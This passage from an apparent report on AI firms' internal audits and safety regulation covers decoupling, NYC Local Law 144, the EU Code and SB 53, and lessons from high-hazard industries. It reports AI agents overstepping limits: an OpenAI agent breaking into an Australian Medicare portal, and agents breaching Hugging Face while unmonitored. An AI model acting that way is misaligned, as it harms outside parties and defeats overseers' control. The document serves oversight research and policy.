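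Professional staff can also make a firm appear compliant. Deng and colleagues cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how American companies built up personnel departments and procedures in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts came to treat the procedures as evidence of good faith, even where companies had not changed how they treated employees. An AI firm could hire certified auditors and point to their certificates after an accident, even if it had never given them the power to delay a launch.

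Shared standards can still be a good idea, but it matters who controls them. INPO has an advisory council drawn mainly from outside the nuclear industry, but in 2007 all 14 of INPO's directors were executives of the companies it evaluated. A body for AI auditors could give outsiders voting seats on its board and apply its most expensive rules only to the most capable models. A start-up with a simple chatbot could follow a short checklist, while a company whose model can break into other firms' computers would have to accept inspections by its rivals' engineers.

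## How law and outside auditors affect internal audits

A government can require a firm to audit its AI systems, publish a safety policy or report incidents. Making the firm act on its auditors' findings is harder, because a firm can often satisfy such rules by producing a document. Sociologists have studied this problem since the 1970s.

### Why organisations adopt rules they do not follow

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, is the classic account of decoupling, the lasting gap between formal policies and daily practice. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many departments, job titles and procedures because funders, regulators and the public expect them, whether or not they help with the work. A school without the expected procedures looks negligent and may lose money or pupils. But the procedures often conflict with each other or with the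 work, so organisations keep them for outsiders to see while staff carry on as before.

Inspection threatens this arrangement because an inspector who compares policy with practice will find the gap. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected such organisations to avoid close inspection or turn it into a ceremony. An AI firm could do this by giving auditors its safety policy and signed release forms, but no record of the arguments that came before the signatures. The gap can arise without anyone intending to deceive, since managers may adopt a policy sincerely and then never give anyone the time to follow it.

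Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals. In Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not easily judge a doctor's treatment or a teacher's lesson, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for monitoring its own quality. Such an audit can reassure the public while revealing little about the treatment or the lesson. Certification of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 carries the same risk.

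Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. One is decoupling, in which an organisation sets up a unit to deal with the auditors and everyone else works as before. The other is that the audit changes the work too much, because staff concentrate on whatever the auditors can check. For example, a safety team that must show auditors 500 completed tests may run 500 easy ones when 50 difficult ones would have revealed more.

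Power relied mainly on argument and examples, but Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied how employers built up personnel departments in response to anti-discrimination law, tested a related idea with court records. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), which she wrote with colleagues, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had not discriminated from the mere existence of written policies and grievance procedures, without asking whether they worked.

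The judges did this most when the worker had little power and when the case depended on something they could not observe directly. Both conditions could apply to AI. A person harmed by a chatbot usually has far less money than its developer, and a judge cannot see whether a model tends to deceive. If every large developer has a safety framework and an advisory group, courts may come to accept those as proof of reasonable care, and the firms would then have helped define the legal standard they are held to.

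### When firms keep their promises to police themselves

Some firms do keep such promises. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to reduce penalties for companies that found their own violations, reported them promptly and corrected them. A company that used this policy was in effect promising to police itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which companies kept that promise, using data from American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

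They found that three conditions mattered:

- **Surveillance:** facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely.
- **Threats:** they were more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.
- **Past record:** facilities that had complied poorly in the past were less likely to follow through.

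The first two results can both be true, even though inspections matter partly because they can lead to penalties. A company that volunteers under a direct threat may want only to make the threat go away, while one that volunteers freely probably has some other reason to improve. Inspectors then make it harder for the company to neglect its promise. It also helps when inspectors watch competitors, because a company that pays for compliance is then less likely to lose business to one that does not.

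The study was observational. Regulators choose which companies to inspect, and companies that make promises voluntarily may have been better managed from the start. Even so, the third result gives reason to doubt that self-regulation will reform the worst firms. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

Customers can apply similar pressure. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China certified to a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, which also publishes the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The firms chose how fully to comply based on their own capabilities, what their customers wanted, how closely those customers checked, and what penalties the firms expected customers to impose. Two firms with the same certificate could therefore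 behave quite differently. A bank buying an AI system would learn more by asking how the supplier handled its last ten serious audit findings than by asking for its certificate.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

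The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to fix anything. It relies on publicity and other discrimination laws to make employers act.

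For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, a situation they called "null compliance". An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law.

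Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law does not apply to them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit if its recruiters also read each CV and it says that the tool's score counts no more than their opinion. An outsider would have to watch the recruiters at work to show otherwise.

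This discretion probably also affects what the published audits show. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers use such tools, and 60 of the tools pass that test. If half of the employers with passing tools publish their audits but only two of the other 40 do, the public will see 32 audits, of which 30 (94%) pass, although the true share is 60%.

Auditors have discretion as well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let auditors, or whoever sets their standards, decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if the report discloses this.

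Even a thorough audit under Local Law 144 would miss some serious faults. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview tool's questions in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. A tool that made this mistake equally often for every sex and race would have perfect impact ratios. The same article describes a tutoring company that settled a federal claim that its software had rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The law does not require auditors to compare age groups.

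New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

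Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little checking on its own initiative. Relying on complaints suits this law poorly, because candidates who never learn that an algorithm scored them will not know to complain. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### What EU and Californian rules require inside AI firms

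The rules for frontier AI developers regulate more of how a firm runs itself. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks that could spread across society. A company can show that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the Code, while Meta refused.

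Commitment 8 of the Code's chapter on safety and security has three measures. The first requires a company to divide up responsibility for systemic risk much as the three lines model does:

- a board or another independent body oversees the risks;
- senior executives own them;
- someone such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or product development;
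- someone such as a chief audit executive provides assurance that the whole arrangement is adequate, with the support of an internal audit function or its equivalent.

This gives European officials a reason to ask any signatory who heads its internal audit. The second measure requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did not have enough computing power.

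The third measure is for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples include leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, people being able to challenge decisions about risk, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. It also lists anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and appropriate action by the company on reports that come through its internal channels. Because these are only examples, a company could meet the measure without running a survey, but they give an internal auditor something more specific to check than an instruction to have a good culture.

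California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, puts more weight on publication. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the internal governance they use to carry this out. They must follow the framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the idea behind the law is that companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives public bodies some power to check what they say. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

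| Duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, commitment 8: assign responsibility for systemic risk, fund the work and promote a healthy risk culture | European Commission's AI Office, through the AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code, commitment 9: report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission's AI Office, through the AI Act | As above |
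| SB 53: publish a safety framework and follow it | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |

### How regulators enforce these duties in late 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

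Capacity is a problem, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Information can also be slow to reach Brussels. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

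California said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The problem was how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

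In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That month, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the breach, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). So a breach that a firm had no duty to report can still lead to an investigation, but only once the public knows about it.

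The duty to follow a published framework has already caused a dispute. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says the company will assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without these tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) confirms that the published documents for three releases contain no tiers. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies, and that its older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

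OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and the company and the watchdog may disagree about what the framework requires. An internal auditor could find out in an afternoon whether OpenAI assigned them by asking for the tier sheet for each release. If no sheet existed, this would be a clear example of decoupling, and the company would have been better off learning this from its own auditor than from a watchdog.

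A law that binds firms to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most providers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. If a company says only that it may consider a step, nobody can prove that it broke its promise by not taking that step. Some vagueness is reasonable while the science is uncertain, but it leaves both regulators and internal auditors without a criterion for judging whether the company complied.

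The size of the fines matters as well. Suppose a promised risk assessment would delay a launch by a week and cost a developer $70 million in sales. If skipping it brings a 30% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $300,000. A developer thinking only of money would do the assessment only if the fine exceeded about $233 million. European fines can reach 3% of yearly turnover, which is $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. The Commission may not impose a fine close to the maximum, though, and a firm may care more about the bad publicity than about either fine.

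### The delayed notice of the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, working inside the company without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, nearly three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a fairly exact timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November.

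| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
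| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other senior bodies have heard | 92 |

The first delay occurred because OpenAI did not notice the breach until it looked back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The second delay is harder to excuse because, for at least 29 days, OpenAI had a written record of a weakness in another country's government website and did not tell the people who could repair it. Anyone else who discovered the weakness in that time could have used it. The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last nine days of delay, although an email to a public inbox was an odd way to report that an AI agent had broken into government systems.

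OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. It may have needed part of August to be sure, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long".

In August, OpenAI asked California for a stricter safety law. Its security team had already documented the Medicare breach, but Australia did not yet know about it. This shows how far a company's public position on disclosure can be from its practice in a particular case, though it need not have been hypocrisy, since different teams probably handled the two matters.

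It is unclear whether California's or the EU's rules would have solved the problem. The breach injured nobody, so it would probably have fallen below the threshold in California's SB 53. The EU Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the report goes to the AI Office in Brussels. Services Australia needed to be told first, because it could fix the vulnerability. A disclosure duty should therefore require firms to tell whoever is exposed to the harm as well as the regulator. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

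Disclosure duties can also discourage firms from looking for incidents. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when a company discovers an incident, so it never begins for incidents that remain undiscovered in old logs. OpenAI's review was late, but it found something that a less curious company would have missed. The EPA's self-policing policy addresses this problem by waiving much of the penalty for violations that a company finds through its own audits, if it reports and repairs them quickly. An AI law could do the same and also require companies to search their logs at regular intervals.

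### Levels of assurance in outside audits

A firm's account of an incident is only as reliable as its records and its honesty, so several proposals would let outsiders check it. Brundage and colleagues recommend audits by independent bodies that can see confidential information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much trust an audit deserves.

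| Level | What the auditor can establish | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of existing practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
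| 3 | As level 2, but taking fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels distinguish between audits that people often confuse. A headline that a company "passed an independent audit" could refer to auditors who read a summary or auditors who searched the servers. In the earlier example of the tester's flawed hacking score, an auditor at level 1 might receive the score and a description of the test, and find nothing wrong. An auditor at level 2 who also interviewed the testers would be much more likely to learn that they had left out the tools.

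Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to lapse automatically when the facts behind it change, for instance after a major update. They would let companies correct factual errors but not choose the auditors' measures. Boards would receive the full report even when the public sees a redacted one, which would help directors who otherwise depend on management. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

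The weakest part of any such scheme is how auditors are paid. When the audited company hires the auditor, as happened in Gujarat before the experiment there, an auditor can lose a client by reporting frankly. Brundage and colleagues say other payment models should be explored urgently, and they call for standard contracts and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Cooling-off periods would matter because the field is so small. One person who wrote or advised on Ziosi's report about California's law now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the state office that receives incident reports.

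Outside checks also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework under which a government centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting. If, for example, the centre could finish only six of every ten evaluations in time, the other four models would come out without a completed check. A developer with something to hide would therefore gain by supplying its documents slowly.

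### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and some control over the pace of the whole industry. The embedded evaluators would be outsiders working inside AI companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. Under the proposal, the government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

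Such evaluators could see things that a visiting auditor usually misses. They could attend the meeting where managers decide whether a finding should delay a launch, notice which objections are left out of the minutes, and check months later whether anyone fixed the problem. Internal auditors might gain support, because an executive who wanted to suppress their report would have to hide it from the evaluators too. But staff might write less frankly if they knew outsiders would read every draft.

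Long stays inside a company can weaken an evaluator's independence. American bank supervisors station examiners at the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks, and one interviewee had seen this deference develop within three weeks of starting the job. Rotating evaluators between companies and paying them from a common fund would help.

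Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law, and Amodei says it has also taken other first steps towards the framework. He suggests the law might require a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. It has also put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Amodei argues that voluntary steps cannot be enough, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk. This is a fair reason for a company to do less alone than it would accept as a rule for everyone, but because these steps are voluntary, Anthropic can shorten the wait or stop working with the evaluators whenever it likes.

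Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Like professional licensing, such rules could favour established companies, unless they applied only above a certain level of capability or revenue. Stanton reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so that limit would probably not satisfy him.

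Critics on the other side think Anthropic already has too much say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress as much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. Hashim wrote that the bill arguably made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

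In the November essay, published six weeks after Hashim's article, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also called for decisions to block a model to go through a defined administrative process. Whether Anthropic's lobbyists now ask for the same things will be better evidence of the company's position than the draft or the essay.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. Until a law requires embedded evaluators, an AI company can decide whether to admit them, what they may see and when they have to leave.

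## Do lessons from nuclear power and aviation apply to AI firms?

Much of the evidence on whether organisations act on warnings comes from reactors, aircraft and spacecraft. Applying it to AI firms takes an argument with three premises:

1. Accidents in many industries have the same organisational causes.
2. AI firms have those causes too.
3. The remedies that helped elsewhere work by removing those causes, and do not depend on anything AI firms lack.

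If all three claims are true, the same remedies should help AI firms. People who make this argument tend to defend the claims about causes and assume the one about remedies, but most objections concern the remedies.

Some critics reject the comparison with nuclear technology altogether because AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and develops quickly, and because experts disagree about its risks. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons and arms races rather than power plants. Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can teach something without close similarity, since discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a good reason to study nuclear power, but a firm that copies a nuclear practice needs it to work, so the differences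 matter more to the firm than to a scholar.

### Six causes that accidents may share

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for learning from other industries in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he argued that carmakers blamed drivers and roads for harm that safer cars would have prevented. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model tells two kinds of case apart. Kroll and colleagues argue that a model with an excellent AUC can still be part of a dangerous system, because safety also depends on the people, incentives and procedures around it. They describe six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters.

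| Lesson | Where they find it in past failures | Where they find it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Firms reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Developers see themselves as in a race and replace models quickly |
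| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Findings go through lawyers and public relations staff |
| Safe parts can form an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and certify models one at a time |
| Designers pass responsibility to users | Uber's self-driving car, Air France Flight 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

The Silicon Valley Bank case closely resembles a mishandled audit finding. A stress test by the bank's risk department showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the value of the bank's bonds. In response, the department relaxed the standard by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

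Auditors should distrust fixes that rely on people to catch a system's errors. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The software had failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. People are poor at this because their attention drifts when they have nothing to do. If an AI firm closes a finding by telling users to check the model's answers, an auditor should ask whether those users have the time and information to do it.

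These cases, like the disasters that Barkett and colleagues chose, cannot show how often each factor leads to failure. The categories are also broad enough to fit almost any organisation. If each of the six applied independently to 40% of ordinary firms, about 95% of firms would show at least one (1 − 0.6⁶). Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. The US Navy cut short the Scorpion's overhaul, but nobody has established why the submarine sank in 1968.

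Studies that compare many workplaces provide better support because they don't start from a disaster. They link a poor safety climate to more accidents in many industries. The claim about shared causes is therefore fairly secure for everyday accidents but less so for catastrophes.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

Kroll and colleagues offer little direct evidence from inside frontier AI developers. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, gave some in his *Atlantic* essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published on 3 October 2026. He had helped draft the company's *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

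Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", in a passage that TechCrunch quoted and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relayed. He added that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable, and cited the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

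Aviation learned much of what it knows from crashes, and a firm that likewise fixes each fault after it appears will have fewer faults over time. Whether this makes the firm safer depends on how quickly failures become less likely and how quickly the damage from each one grows. Suppose each new model is 20% less likely to fail than the last, but a failure does 50% more damage. Expected damage then rises by 20% with each model (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), reaching about two and a half times its original level after five models. If the damage per failure grew by only 20%, expected damage would fall by 4% with each model (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96). Robinson and OpenAI in effect disagree about which of these cases describes AI, and neither has published figures that would settle it.

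Robinson wanted AI companies to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He concluded that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

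Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, responded that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He said the company was also strengthening security in its research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

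OpenAI could point to some recent decisions in its defence. It had paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that week because of test results. The cancellation counts against Robinson's description, since the problem was found before the public could use the model. The pause fits his description better, because it came after the agents had broken into another company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, which suggests the breach was not an isolated failure.

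Robinson is one witness from one company. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone. His account of the pace matches what many others working in AI have told researchers. His remark about colleagues is weaker evidence, because he could not have met everyone at a large company. OpenAI could easily check it by counting the staff who have worked in a high-hazard industry and how many of them have any say over a launch.

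In a passage relayed by Bot Mutiny, Robinson explained that he left OpenAI because people there were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely found time to think about major changes, let alone make them. A firm that busy could accept an auditor's finding about a single model and still have no time for one about how the firm itself works. Robinson concluded that much of the incentive for safety would have to come from outside the company.

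### What nuclear plants have that AI firms lack

In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim, who researches AI risk and policy, argues that AI firms badly need a safety culture and that without one, audits and standards turn into box-ticking. But he sets out several obstacles to building one, and doubts that AI firms can do it the way other industries did.

Staff at AI firms are less exposed to the harm their work can cause than pilots or reactor operators are. A pilot usually dies in the same crash as the passengers, and a reactor's operators work beside it. Most harms from AI fall on people outside the firm, and the worst are rare or still in the future, so staff get few reminders of the danger.

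Personal exposure seems to matter less than this suggests. Drug errors hurt patients rather than nurses, but in Edmondson's study the hospital units that discussed mistakes openly recorded many more of them. Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were themselves at risk, yet they worked near a corroding reactor lid for six years without finding the corrosion. A firm can also create personal consequences where none exist, for example by tying an executive's pay to whether serious findings get fixed. Shared liability creates similar consequences for American nuclear operators.

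Manheim also points out that a safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, and people in AI do not agree. Even those who want AI to learn from nuclear power are divided. Robinson worries about artificial minds that could be smarter than people. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of hypothetical future AI risks as a distraction from the harm that existing systems do, especially to marginalised groups. An auditor who followed Robinson would test whether agents can escape a sandbox, while one who followed Kroll and colleagues would look at who loses a job or a benefit because of a model's error.

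A firm does not have to settle that dispute before it starts. Kroll and colleagues recommend a method called STAMP, developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, which avoids estimating probabilities. A simplified version has four steps, shown here for an AI agent in a test environment:

1. The team lists the losses it will not accept, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls the agent, and what information comes back. A monitoring program can halt the agent, for instance, and an engineer can switch the monitor on or off.
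3. For each control, the team asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, late or stopped too soon. Here it would find that the agent could go anywhere if nobody had switched the monitor on.
4. The team removes the danger if it can, perhaps by disconnecting the test environment from the internet. Otherwise it adds a control, such as a rule that the agent cannot start until the monitor is running.

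OpenAI reportedly underestimated the model that breached Hugging Face, and so was not running its new monitoring on it. A team using this method would have asked about a missing monitor whether or not anyone thought the model was dangerous. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis covers only what the team puts in the diagram, and that a detailed diagram can give people false confidence. No one yet knows how well the method works for systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following a written design.

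Manheim's point about routines is harder to answer. Safety cultures in other industries rely on checklists and drills, which keep people's attention on dangers they already know, such as engine fires. Most of the risks that worry people about advanced AI can't be put on a checklist, so a firm can't reinforce its culture through the same kind of repetition. Manheim suggests searching for future risks through formal risk analysis, red-teaming and audits.

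Other exercises also work without a list of known dangers. In a premortem, which Barkett and colleagues recommend before each launch, staff imagine that the launch has failed, which makes it easier for them to voice doubts. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately break parts of a live service to see whether it recovers. Auditors could test an escalation path in a similar way. With the knowledge of one senior executive, they could plant a flawed test result in a launch file and see whether anyone stops the launch. If reviewers caught six of ten planted results, the firm would have an estimate of how often its reviews catch such flaws, which a survey could not provide. The firm would have to do this rarely and explain it afterwards, or staff would come to distrust the auditors.

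### Whether start-up habits can change

AI firms took many of their habits from universities, where few researchers consider how their work might cause harm, and from start-ups that value speed. Manheim warns that such cultures are hard to change once they have formed. He adds that managers who want to put safety first will struggle if they hire few people who care about it.

Kroll and colleagues answer with an example from the technology industry. Site reliability engineering, which Google developed, keeps large internet services running while engineers constantly change them. Its main tool is the error budget. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers can launch new features until the budget runs out, and then they must work on reliability instead.

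Importantly, executives agree to the rule before they know which launch it will delay. Google's textbook says the budget removes politics from the negotiation between reliability staff and product developers. Kroll and colleagues think the politics happens earlier, when leaders commit to the rule. Leaders can still overrule it, but the culture deliberately makes this difficult, and they must afterwards review what happened.

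The example shows that fast-moving software firms can accept limits on launches, but not that they will do so for safety. Outages are common, easy to measure and expensive for the company that has them. A chatbot's bad advice may harm someone without any consequences for the developer for years, and a firm cannot allow a set number of catastrophes each month as it can with outages. Where safety conflicts with a firm's interests even in the long run, Kroll and colleagues expect the firm to commit to it only under outside pressure such as regulation.

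A firm may also copy the visible part of a safety practice, such as appointing an official critic, and leave out whatever made it work. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was insincere or others saw it as a formality. A critic also needs information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

Documents can become empty rituals in the same way. Andrew Smart, who co-wrote *Unsafe at any AUC*, also helped write the SMACTR audit framework, which produces a lot of documentation. But *Unsafe at any AUC* warns against treating documentation as a "talisman" and notes how little research has tested whether it improves safety. As a remedy, Kroll and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which concerns will stop a launch, so that staff do not have to win the argument again each time. A firm that adopts flight-style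 checklists but has never delayed anything because of an unticked box is probably following them only as a ritual.

### Which practices transfer

The objections apply to some practices much more than to others. The table sorts seven practices by how much a firm must already know about the hazard.

| Practice | What the firm needs to know | Prospects at an AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Little knowledge of the hazard** | | |
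| Protected reporting | That staff may notice things managers miss | Good |
| Independent reporting lines | Who gains from a launch and who controls the reviewers' pay | Good |
| Written answers to dissent | What the objection was and who decided | Good |
| Tracked repairs | What the finding was and how to repeat the test | Good, though retraining can undo a repair |
| **A mature technical standard** | | |
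| Numerical risk limits | How often each safeguard fails, and whether safeguards fail together | Poor for catastrophic risks |
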